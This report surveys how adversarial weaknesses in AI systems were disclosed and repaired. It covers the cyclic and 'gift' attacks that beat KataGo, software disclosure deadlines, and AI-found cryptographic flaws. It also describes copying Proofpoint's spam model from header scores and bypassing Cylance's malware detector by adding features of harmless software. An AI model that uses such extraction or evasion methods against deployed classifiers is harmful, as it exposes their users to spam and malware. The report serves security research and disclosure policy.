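Some strategies that people can understand are much harder to use. The researchers later found a "gift" attack, in which KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and gets nothing in return. KataGo needs to recapture immediately, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position prevents this, so the adversary saves a group that should have died. The trained adversary won 91% of games this way against KataGo at 512 visits per move. Pelrine could describe the method but made it work only once, against KataGo limited to one visit per move. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The researchers suggest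 in *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, that the attack also depends on a delicate balance of move values across the board, which people find hard to learn.

### Who knew what, and when

The first version of the paper appeared in early November 2022 and described only the passing trick. Many Go players objected that KataGo had won those games by any rules that people use. In a Reddit discussion started by xutw21, David Wu called the work good and interesting overall but criticised the claim that KataGo was near-superhuman at the 64 visits used in the strongest test. He wrote that programs typically use millions of visits per move in real matches. On 7 November, in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* (2022), he judged the result valid but of no practical interest to players.

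David Wu probably learned of the attack when everyone else did, since neither of these responses nor the paper mentions an earlier warning. According to a comment under *Adversarial policies beat professional-level Go AIs*, he tried to reproduce the attack from the published games, found that even a tiny amount of search stopped the losing passes, and suspected a bug in the software that ran the matches. A private report beforehand would probably have settled whether there was such a bug. The final paper thanks him for advice on working with KataGo but doesn't say when he gave it.

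The cyclic attack followed within weeks. In *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI, the research institute where several of the researchers worked, dates the disclosure to December 2022. In mid-December KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. On 18 December a forum member posted a game from the revised paper, and about four hours later another replied that KataGo was already training on similar positions. Publication and the first repair therefore came close together, and it is unclear whether a private warning preceded either. At some point the researchers also gave David Wu game records to use in training. They released their code, put many games on a website, and let the public play the adversary on a Go server for a month.

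David Wu already knew about the underlying misjudgement. In a post on 18 December he wrote that he had tested other Go programs a couple of years earlier and found that they had "tons of trouble" with ring-shaped groups. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before the adversary did. Such groups are rare in normal play, so there were few examples to train on, but the adversary could produce as many as Wu needed.

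So people could know about the weakness for years while attackers and the developer did little with that knowledge. Once the researchers released a working method and its games, attackers could copy them and the developer could use them to train KataGo. This makes it hard to withhold only the dangerous part of such a finding, although the researchers could have given the games only to David Wu.

The researchers handled their next attacks differently. They told KataGo's developers about two attacks on a network from December 2023, and the developers added positions from both to the training data in February 2024. The paper came out in June. This is roughly the order coordinated disclosure calls for, although the weakness still existed at publication.

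### What the repairs achieved

In the Reddit discussion, David Wu asked whether training KataGo on the positions that beat it would make it broadly robust or protect it only narrowly, so that a slightly updated adversary could beat it again. For cyclic attacks, such training has so far given only narrow protection.

In the December 2022 repair, the developers started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games, but later raised it to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring. The network learned gradually. In one test position, the probability it gave to the correct move rose from 2% to 7.8% over three successive versions. David Wu explained that the network had to learn the last steps of a capture before it could recognise the value of the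 first.

By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, adding about 50% to the computing power they had originally used to train it. The retuned version won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. It still attacked a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner, according to the project page *Early adversarial training*.

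Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence more thoroughly. One was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had by then continued for another year. The retuned cyclic attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and the gift attack also succeeded. After the developers added positions from both attacks to the training, a new adversary, which differed mainly in making a bigger ring, beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

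For the next defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, the defender learned to beat almost every attack it had seen, as long as it could search a little. But when they trained the adversary once more against the final defender, it won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. This took about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defender. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

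The last defence tested David Wu's theory about convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program using a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retuned cyclic attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played it before, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Convolution alone is therefore unlikely to cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

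| Version of KataGo or other defender | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retuned cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Retuned cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
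| Vision transformer | Retuned cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The table's rows show that an attacker willing to retrain could beat every version of KataGo, but that the repairs stopped anyone who only copied the published adversary. They don't show whether KataGo became safer from year to year, because they differ in the amount of search and in how long the adversary trained. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them.

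The repairs may have done less to stop human attackers. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with two of the new cyclic attacks. One succeeded at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts, and the other, which used a bigger ring, succeeded at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

### KataGo since 2024

The researchers' published tests stop at the May 2024 network. In 2026 KataGo's developers released a network based on transformers, which AI Sensei, an online service that analyses Go games, now uses for all customers. AI Sensei's announcement, *Transformers are here*, describes the network as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but doesn't mention cyclic attacks.

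The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained gives some reason to expect that the weakness remains in the 2026 network. However, their program was much weaker and had never trained on ring positions, whereas KataGo's developers had been adding such positions to its training data for years. Tseng and colleagues also cite a separate experiment in which a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network did, but still made mistakes. Testing whether the weakness remains would require training a new adversary against the 2026 network, since the old adversary had already stopped working by May 2023.

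### What publication gained and cost

The public argument improved the research. Critics pointed out that the passing trick relied on unusual rules and very little search, and the next version of the attack needed neither. One of the critics, Pelrine, argued with the researchers on Reddit in November 2022, later joined them, and showed that a person could carry out the attack. Online players supplied new ring positions for the repair, and others showed that the weakness affected programs the researchers had not yet tested. A private report to David Wu could have led to the first repair, but probably not to all of these results.

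The harm fell mainly on other Go players. Someone who knows the trick can use it against bots to gain a rank they haven't earned. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one member reported that people were using it on another server, and another expected "a mess in ratings". Nobody seems to have measured how much cheating followed.

People who never update their software also kept the weakness. David Wu told forum members that KataGo's smaller networks were old and mostly predated any training on blind spots. One member was still using a version from February 2020 and had no complaints, because KataGo still gives excellent guidance on games in which nobody tries to build a ring. If an agent guarded something valuable, a published attack would remain useful against every copy its owner had not replaced.

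Publication also exposed programs from other developers. In early 2023 the researchers wrote that they were still trying to get access to FineArt, a closed program made by the Chinese company Tencent, to test it. By then the cyclic attack had been public for about two months, and people later used it to beat FineArt. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on an open program and then use it on a closed one.

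These consequences were acceptable in a board game, where the worst outcome is an undeserved rank, but would be much harder to accept for an agent that drives vehicles or trades shares. About 17 months passed between KataGo's first repair and the network of May 2024, which still lost more than half its games to a new version of the attack. Software developers usually get far less time before the person who found a flaw publishes it, so a deadline alone would not have protected KataGo's users. Someone who found a similar weakness in a more dangerous agent would have to ask whether its operators could limit the harm in other ways, such as having a person check its decisions or taking it out of service.

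## Software vulnerability disclosure: its rules and measured effects

Organisations that report flaws in ordinary software typically give the developer a fixed period of 45 to 120 days before publishing the details. They have applied such deadlines to thousands of flaws, so there is far more evidence about how developers and attackers respond to disclosure in ordinary software than in AI agents. AI is now straining this system, and in November 2026 one of the best-known teams announced that it would cut its deadline by two thirds.

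### From a private report to a public advisory

Suppose the hospital robot that follows yellow tape also has an ordinary software flaw. Staff control it from a web page with a login form, and a researcher discovers that a certain web address skips the form. Anyone on the hospital's guest wi-fi can use that address to drive the robot.

The researcher first reports the flaw privately to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer doesn't reply, or if several manufacturers use the same control page, the researcher can ask CERT/CC to coordinate. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff try to confirm the report and may decline even a valid one, for instance because the flaw is minor or they lack time. If they accept, they contact the manufacturer and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt, whether or not the manufacturer replies, unless they negotiate another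 date with the researcher.

The manufacturer then judges how urgent the flaw is (triage), corrects the code that fails to check for a login, and releases an update. If the repair will take a while, the hospital can block access to the control page from its guest network in the meantime.

The flaw also needs a CVE number, an identifier from a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that the manufacturer, the hospital and the makers of security tools know they mean the same flaw. Many large developers are allowed to assign these numbers to flaws in their own products. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC staff let those developers do so, and assign the number themselves if no affected developer can or will.

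Finally, CERT/CC publishes an advisory called a Vulnerability Note. The note credits the researcher and includes the manufacturer's statement, even if the manufacturer disputes the finding. According to CERT/CC's guidance on coordination, the CVE record also feeds into the US National Vulnerability Database. The robot remains vulnerable until the hospital installs the update.

### Who sets the deadline

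CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities after 45 days whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Its staff consider 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubt that a shorter one would help. They also oppose waiting indefinitely for a fix, because finders who don't expect publication often publish on their own to force the developer to act.

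Google's Project Zero team looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. According to the team's FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019), its researchers let developers choose the publication date for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came, so the team adopted a 90-day deadline. The security firm VulnCheck allows more time but gives no extensions, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

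| | CERT/CC | Project Zero | VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | 120 days |
| If attackers already use the flaw | Probably sooner than 45 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Extensions | Negotiable | Rare | None |

Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows an exception when publication would probably cause widespread harm that a delay could help prevent. The team has made exceptions five times in 12 years. The longest gave developers 216 days to address Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in the design of computer processors. Another covered four flaws in Samsung modem chips that let attackers run their own code on the chips over the internet.

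The two organisations disagree about whether to tell a limited group about a vulnerability before publication. CERT/CC may inform anyone it trusts who can help with the solution, including outside experts, developers whose products are not affected, and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. Project Zero declines requests for early access by default. It has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to tell.

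### Announcing a report without its details

A finder can also announce that a report exists but keep the details of the flaw private. Since July 2025, Project Zero has published the developer, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. For the robot, the notice might read: "Control software, reported 3 March, deadline 1 June."

Willis (2025), announcing the trial for Project Zero, wrote that the notices were for companies further down the supply chain. A chip maker may finish a fix long before the phone makers that use its chips deliver it to customers. A phone maker that sees the notice can ask the chip maker about it and prepare to ship the update.

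Willis expected the notices to draw more public attention to unfixed flaws but not to help attackers, since every complex product has flaws and an attacker learns only that one more exists. That seems right for a product with millions of lines of code, but less so for a small program with only a few places to look. The notices also omit severity, so a phone maker can't use them to decide which reports to follow up first.

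Little is known about what happens after developers fix a flaw. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page has a column for the date on which the first user's device was known to be protected. On 3 November 2026, that date was unknown for 46 of the 57 flaws reported in 2026 that developers had dealt with.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Deadlines like these are voluntary. On 11 September 2026 the European Union began enforcing a legal duty to report under Article 14 of its Cyber Resilience Act. The Act covers hardware and software products sold in the EU that connect to a device or network.

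A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared platform. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

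If a researcher reports a flaw in the robot's login page and nobody has attacked it, the manufacturer can repair it without telling any authority. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents on a similar timetable. The Act requires them to tell a limited group of officials quickly but doesn't require anyone to publish technical details, so it is closer to restricted reporting than to full publication.

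### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

Publishing a flaw could make developers fix it faster, but it could also help attackers. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) examined both effects. The best-known estimate of the effect on developers comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010), which used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. Public disclosure made a developer that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

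For example, if a developer has a 4% chance of releasing a patch in any week while the flaw is private, the average wait is 25 weeks. Multiplying the weekly chance by 2.5 raises it to 10% and cuts the average wait to 10 weeks.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 had gone without a patch and found that the curves contradicted the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. This simple plot seems to conflict with the 2010 paper's result, but both can be true. If finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and developers fix dangerous flaws first, privately reported flaws will appear to be patched faster even if publicity helps. The 2010 paper used a statistical model to separate these effects and found that developers respond faster to severe flaws. However, nobody randomly assigned flaws to public or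 private disclosure, so other differences between the two groups could remain. The data also come from a time when far fewer programs updated themselves.

Project Zero gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. By July 2025, it had reported 2,131 flaws under this deadline, and developers had fixed 95.5% of them before publication. One developer responded 40% faster over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often.

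These figures show that large developers can usually meet a 90-day deadline, but not how much the deadline sped up fixes. Developers might have become faster anyway, and Project Zero chose which two developers to mention. It also acknowledges that some developers fix the flaws it reports before those reported without a deadline. Some of its faster fixes may therefore delay fixes for flaws that other people reported, including worse ones.

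### How attackers respond to publication

Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared attacks on flaws that finders published immediately, known as full disclosure, with attacks on flaws that finders first reported privately. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms. They report in a summary for the LSE's business blog that full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more firms, but that the attacks also ended sooner. The total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure.

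Mitra and Ransbotham infer that full disclosure also made defenders act sooner, since attackers give up on methods that have stopped working. This is plausible, but the alerts record attacks, not repairs. They also don't show how many attacks succeeded. An attack in the first week, when nobody has a patch, is more likely to succeed than one in the tenth week, so the same number of attacks could do very different amounts of damage.

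Detection systems mostly recognise attacks that someone has already described, so some of the attacks that seemed to start early may only have been easier to spot. Firms with such systems are also better defended than most, and Mitra and Ransbotham warn that poorer and less sophisticated groups may suffer more of the harm from disclosure.

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras studied attacks that exploited software flaws before the flaws were published. They used records of files downloaded to 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. For malicious files that experts had later linked to particular flaws, they looked for the date each file first appeared on one of the computers. If a file appeared before its flaw was published, attackers had known about the flaw in secret.

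Researchers found 18 software flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed. Experts had not previously known about these early attacks for 11 of the flaws. The early attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

The striking rise in attacks after disclosure doesn't show that silence would have been safer. Attackers had already been using all 18 flaws, for about ten months on average, against people who had no reason to look for a problem. These early victims may have been few but valuable targets, and many later attacks may have hit computers that were already patched. The study also can't show how often attackers find a flaw before it is public, because it includes only flaws that they did find early. Developers often release the patch on the day the flaw becomes public, so some attackers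 may have learned the method from the patch.

The two attack studies are compatible because Bilge and Dumitras compare attacks before and after publication, while Mitra and Ransbotham compare two ways of publishing. Together they suggest that publication reliably attracts attackers and that a private warning mostly delays them. Whether the delay helps depends on what defenders do in that time. In the robot's case, a hospital benefits a lot if it installs the update in the first week and hardly at all if it never does.

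### More flaws and shorter deadlines

All of these studies predate AI systems that can find flaws by themselves. By mid-November 2026, public records listed over 100,000 vulnerabilities for the year, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, roughly the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400 in 2026.

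Finding software flaws has become easier more quickly than fixing them has. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by its models, many through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to a powerful model to secure their software. According to a November 2026 article in Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed. The final proportion will be higher, because some of the reports were probably too recent for anyone to have fixed the flaws. But someone still has to check each report, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

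Project Zero, which finds and reports flaws, has the same problem. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and that it can no longer negotiate with developers over each one. It therefore adopted a simpler rule on 13 November 2026. It publishes the details of each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whatever has happened in the meantime. This period will fall to 30 days in two steps.

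The old rule gave users 30 days to install a patch before the details were published, provided the developer had finished the patch within 90 days. A developer that released a patch on day 85 could expect publication on day 115, but under the new rule it comes on day 90. A developer that finishes on day 10 now gets more time than before, because the old rule would have led to publication on day 40. The 30-day deadline will remove this advantage.

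Silvanovich gives two reasons for the change. Attackers with AI models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details private after the patch is released protects hardly anyone. Attackers are also more likely to find the same flaw while the developer is still working on it. If they had a 1% chance of finding it each month, the risk that they would find it during a 90-day wait would be about 3%. At 20% a month, the risk would be 49% over 90 days and 20% over 30 days.

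AI models also make it more dangerous to publish an unfixed flaw. Project Zero used to argue that publishing one gave attackers little help, because a report usually covered one link in a chain of flaws, and turning it into an attack took skilled work. AI models can now do much of that work. Shorter deadlines therefore help only if developers fix flaws faster, since otherwise attackers will get the details earlier.

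Developers made this point when Project Zero consulted them, and Project Zero agreed to shorten the deadline in stages. They also worried that a tight deadline would cause minor flaws to be fixed before serious ones, or that developers who could not meet it would stop trying. Silvanovich replies that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it.

Of the 57 flaws on Project Zero's list that developers had dealt with by 3 November 2026, 54 took no more than 90 days, 36 no more than 60 and only 19 no more than 30. These figures leave out slow repairs, because 44 more reports were still open and within the deadline, 33 of them at Apple. Another six were past the deadline and unfixed, five of them in Google's own Pixel and Android products. But developers dealt with 18 of the 57 flaws between day 61 and day 90, so some may be working to the deadline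 and could move faster if it were shorter.

### A broken signature scheme that nobody used

Two cryptography findings from the second half of 2026 show how much the right disclosure depends on who is using the flawed system. The first was an attack on HAWK, one of nine candidates in the third round of a US competition for digital signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is genuine.

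Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Two mathematicians had already shown that a hidden symmetry in the lattice would make HAWK much easier to attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), they said at the time that their result did not affect HAWK. The model then found a symmetry that does affect HAWK.

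The earlier result was safe to publish only while nobody could supply the missing step. Someone who releases a partial explanation of an AI agent's weakness must likewise guess how much work it leaves for an attacker and how soon AI will be able to do that work.

HAWK's designers had offered its smallest version as a target for such attempts. The expected work of recovering a secret key for that version fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and Anthropic's program needs less than four hours on a large server. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many for any attacker.

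Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they helped verify it. On 28 July it published a full paper and working code for the smallest version, and announced the attack on the competition's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling the size of its parameters would have restored its strength but made it too cumbersome to compete.

No product used HAWK, so publishing the attack put nobody at risk. It also let other cryptographers check the attack and look for the same weakness elsewhere. Anthropic recognised that this was the easy case. In its announcement, it asked what researchers should do if a model broke a system that people already relied on, and called for discussion among academics, governments and industry.

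### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

The question became practical within months. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But on the same day, the National Security Agency urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to methods that resist quantum computers.

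The agencies did not say which systems were affected or how badly. Geller (2026) reported the next day, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the newer algorithms quickly. Also on 3 December, NIST (2026), which runs the competition to which HAWK had been submitted, said it remained confident in its new standards.

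Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement, in which they confirmed that the weaknesses were in the mathematics itself, not in anyone's code. They also had to explain that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices. The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They restricted internal access to the findings and kept even the dates of discovery private.

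The weaknesses are mathematical and can't be patched, so the remedy is to replace the affected algorithms with the new standards. Organisations already had good reason to do this because of quantum computers, and they can do it without knowing how the attack works. It was therefore reasonable to publish only that the weaknesses existed and roughly how severe they were. If there had been no replacement, a warning without details would have given defenders much less to act on.

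Because the findings are secret, outside cryptographers can't check them, and an organisation that can't replace all its systems at once can't tell which to replace first. Attackers also learned that there was something to find.

It is uncertain how long the secret will last. Researchers at the two companies found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, and the joint statement notes that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years moving their own systems to the new standards, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

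## Model weaknesses reported to vendors: CyberBattleSim, Proofpoint and Cylance

Companies can receive reports of weaknesses in a product's learned model as well as in its ordinary code. Faced with such findings, Microsoft labelled the reports as enhancements, Proofpoint advised its customers to change some settings, and BlackBerry Cylance began sending out a fix within days.

Only Microsoft's case involves an agent, and that agent existed only in a simulator. Proofpoint's spam filter and Cylance's malware detector protected paying customers from real attackers, but they are classifiers, which sort one email or file at a time and don't act over a series of steps.

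### An intruder that kept attacking its own computers

CyberBattleSim is Microsoft's simulator of attacks on a company network. The agent plays an intruder that starts on one infected computer and repeatedly chooses another computer to attack and a flaw to exploit. It earns a reward for each computer it takes over and a large bonus for taking over the whole network.

*AIRS* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of the same name for finding the critical steps in a single episode. Like EDGE, it needs only recorded states and final rewards. A recurrent neural network summarises the episode up to each step t as a list of numbers, x_t. A second network, g, turns this summary into a value, and a third, θ, gives that value a weight. The predicted final reward is

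r = θ(x₀)g(x₀) + θ(x₁)g(x₁) + … + θ(x_T)g(x_T) + b,

where b is a constant. The weights are the explanation. EDGE uses the same weights for every episode, but AIRS computes new ones each time, so a developer can use it to find out where one particular run went wrong.

Yu and colleagues included the comparison with randomly chosen steps that the EDGE and StateMask papers lack. They replaced the agent's action at the step AIRS ranked highest with a random action, and compared the change in reward with the change from disrupting a random step. AIRS beat random choice and the other explanation methods in all the applications they tested. But when they disrupted 30% of the steps in a driving simulator, every method, including AIRS, did worse than random choice. This supports the earlier finding that a ranking of steps helps most when an attacker can interfere only briefly.

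In one failed run in CyberBattleSim, the agent kept attacking computers it already controlled instead of looking for new ones. AIRS picked out a step in the middle of the run. When the researchers replayed the run up to that step, substituted a single random action, and let the agent continue, it took over the whole network.

AIRS identified the moment, but Yu and colleagues had to work out the cause of the behaviour themselves, and they traced it to two errors in the reward design. The design did not penalise the agent for the time it used, and it rewarded attacks between two computers the agent already controlled. They corrected the errors, trained new agents, and measured how often the attacks succeeded over 500 runs.

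| Reward design | Success on a chain-shaped network | Success on a random network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| With a cost for time | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| With no reward for attacking owned computers | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| With both corrections | 99.7% | 92.5% |

On the random network, the time penalty accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The other correction, used alone, lowered the success rate by two percentage points, though this could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues suggest this correction left the agent with too few rewards to learn from.

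A programmer could fix both errors by rewriting ordinary code, although anyone who had already trained an agent on the old rewards would have to retrain it. A policy is often harder to repair. Yu and colleagues also studied an agent for "selfish mining", a way of cheating other users of a cryptocurrency. They made the agent choose a different action at random in each of the five states that AIRS flagged most often. The agent's results improved in two of the states and worsened in three. A developer who received only the list of critical states would not know which ones to change.

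### Microsoft's response

Yu and colleagues filed two bug reports. Microsoft acknowledged the findings and labelled them enhancements to the simulator. The researchers don't report how long this took or whether Microsoft changed the code.

The label seems reasonable. The errors put nobody's computer at risk, so there was no reason to keep them secret or set a deadline. Anyone with the simulator's code could make the same corrections without waiting for Microsoft.

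This agent is also an intruder, so reporting its weakness to the developer would help the developer build a better one. If criminals used such an agent on real networks, defenders would gain the most from knowing its weakness, because they might be able to keep it busy with computers it had already captured. Coordinated disclosure is based on the assumption that the public is safer once the developer has repaired the product, which may be false for an attacking agent.

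### Scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Proofpoint's Email Protection product filters spam for companies. It wrote a score from its spam model into the header of an email, the technical information sent with a message, which mail programs normally hide. In 2019 two security consultants, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, collected sets of scored emails and trained a "copy-cat" model on them, as they describe in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*. An attacker can test draft emails on such a copy as often as they like without Proofpoint noticing, and send only the ones that score well.

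A score explains little, because it is a single number that gives no reason for the decision. But an attacker with enough scored examples can train a copy of the model and compute importance maps or any other explanation from it, much as the attacker built by Wu and colleagues did after imitating its victim. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) note in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that building an exploitable copy takes a large number of examples of both spam and legitimate mail, which makes the security impact hard to judge.

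Landers and Pearce (2019) presented the work on 7 September 2019 in *42*, a talk at the DerbyCon security conference. *Proof-Pudding* (moohax, 2019), the repository with their code, dates from 9 September. The weakness received a CVE number on 30 March 2020, 205 days after the talk. According to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), a copy of the record, the number was reserved on the day the entry appeared, so the "2019" in it doesn't mean that the entry had been held privately since 2019. Cattell and colleagues call it the first CVE number for a problem caused by a machine-learning model.

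It is unclear when Proofpoint learned of the work. Pearce and Landers don't mention a private warning in their description of the code, and neither does Proofpoint in its advisory, *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). The company wrote the advisory more than six months after the code became public.

In its disclosure policy, Proofpoint asks finders not to reveal even that a confirmed flaw exists until the company has published a mitigation. It threatens to ban anyone who discloses earlier without its consent and to hold them liable for damages. This policy may not have applied in 2019. A finder who followed it would depend on Proofpoint to publish promptly, and the slow public response in this case gives some reason to doubt that it would.

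In the advisory, Proofpoint confirmed that all versions of Email Protection were affected but rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10. It said the copied score was an intermediate result that the product didn't use directly to block spam. It also said most customers ran a second spam engine that updated its model in real time for each recipient, which would make it much harder to copy from a batch of old scores. These are good reasons to expect limited harm, but they come from the vendor. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the National Vulnerability Database, describes how insights from the copied model could help an attacker write emails that score well, but it doesn't give a count of such emails that reached an inbox.

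### Hiding the score as a repair

Proofpoint recommended that customers turn on a setting that rejects mail to addresses that don't exist, but it did not announce a new model. Without that setting, a customer's mail server could return such messages to the sender with the spam scores still attached, which gave outsiders a way to collect the scores. Customers could also stop the product from adding scores to messages at all. Proofpoint said that customers mostly used the scores to see the filter's results in other services, and that removing the scores would not make the filter less effective.

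Rejecting mail to false addresses stops outsiders from getting the scores this way and lets the customer's own staff keep using them. It doesn't stop someone who already has a mailbox at the company and can read the headers there. Removing the score stops that person too, but staff then lose a way to check how the filter treated a message.

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the harm. By that definition, both settings are mitigations, because they make it harder to build a new copy but can't withdraw the scored emails that Pearce and Landers had already published. How long an old copy stays useful depends on how quickly the original changes. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, though the advisory doesn't specify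 how often the company retrained the model.

The same mitigation could work for some agents. Suppose a screen on the hospital robot shows the probability of each action the robot is considering. A thief in the corridor could use a phone to record how those probabilities change as people and objects move around. Turning off the display would take minutes, while retraining the robot might take weeks.

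Turning it off would leave the robot's actions visible, so it would do little to stop someone who could watch enough of them to train a copy. It would hinder the thief more, who sees only a few dozen deliveries a day.

### A way past Cylance's malware detector

CylancePROTECT relied mainly on a neural network to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber studied the product and found that the model gave far too much weight to superficial features of harmless software. A malicious program with those features could pass as harmless and still do the same damage.

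Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that this worked for all ten malicious programs on a list of the most common, and for up to 88.5% of 384 others. Cylance's own tests found a success rate of 50%, according to the CERT Coordination Center's Vulnerability Note *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, the attack and the blog post together took the company about a week.

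Outsiders could also see the scores from Cylance's model, which appeared in the product's log file. Hiding the scores would have achieved much less than at Proofpoint, because the product included the model and Skylight found a way to run the scoring software directly on its own computer. Limiting an output can only work if that output is the attacker's main source of information about the model.

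### From publication to patch

Skylight spoke to a journalist before publishing its findings on 18 July 2019, but did not warn Cylance. The journalist interviewed Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, for Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). Permeh did not yet know the details of the attack, so the company may have heard of the problem from the press. Cylance says it became aware of the problem on 18 July.

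Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the researchers "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability", but Cylance called it one in its reply. The researchers saw their work as a test of whether a security product can rely on AI alone, with Cylance as a convenient example. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, accepted that the finding was real but called the way Skylight disclosed it "completely irresponsible".

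Skylight's decision was less unusual among machine-learning researchers than among security researchers. Spring and colleagues describe a "zero notification paradigm" in which researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to publish results without first telling the people who develop or use the affected algorithm. This causes little trouble when the target is a laboratory algorithm, but they predicted it would conflict with security practice when the target was a widely used product, as it already had in this case.

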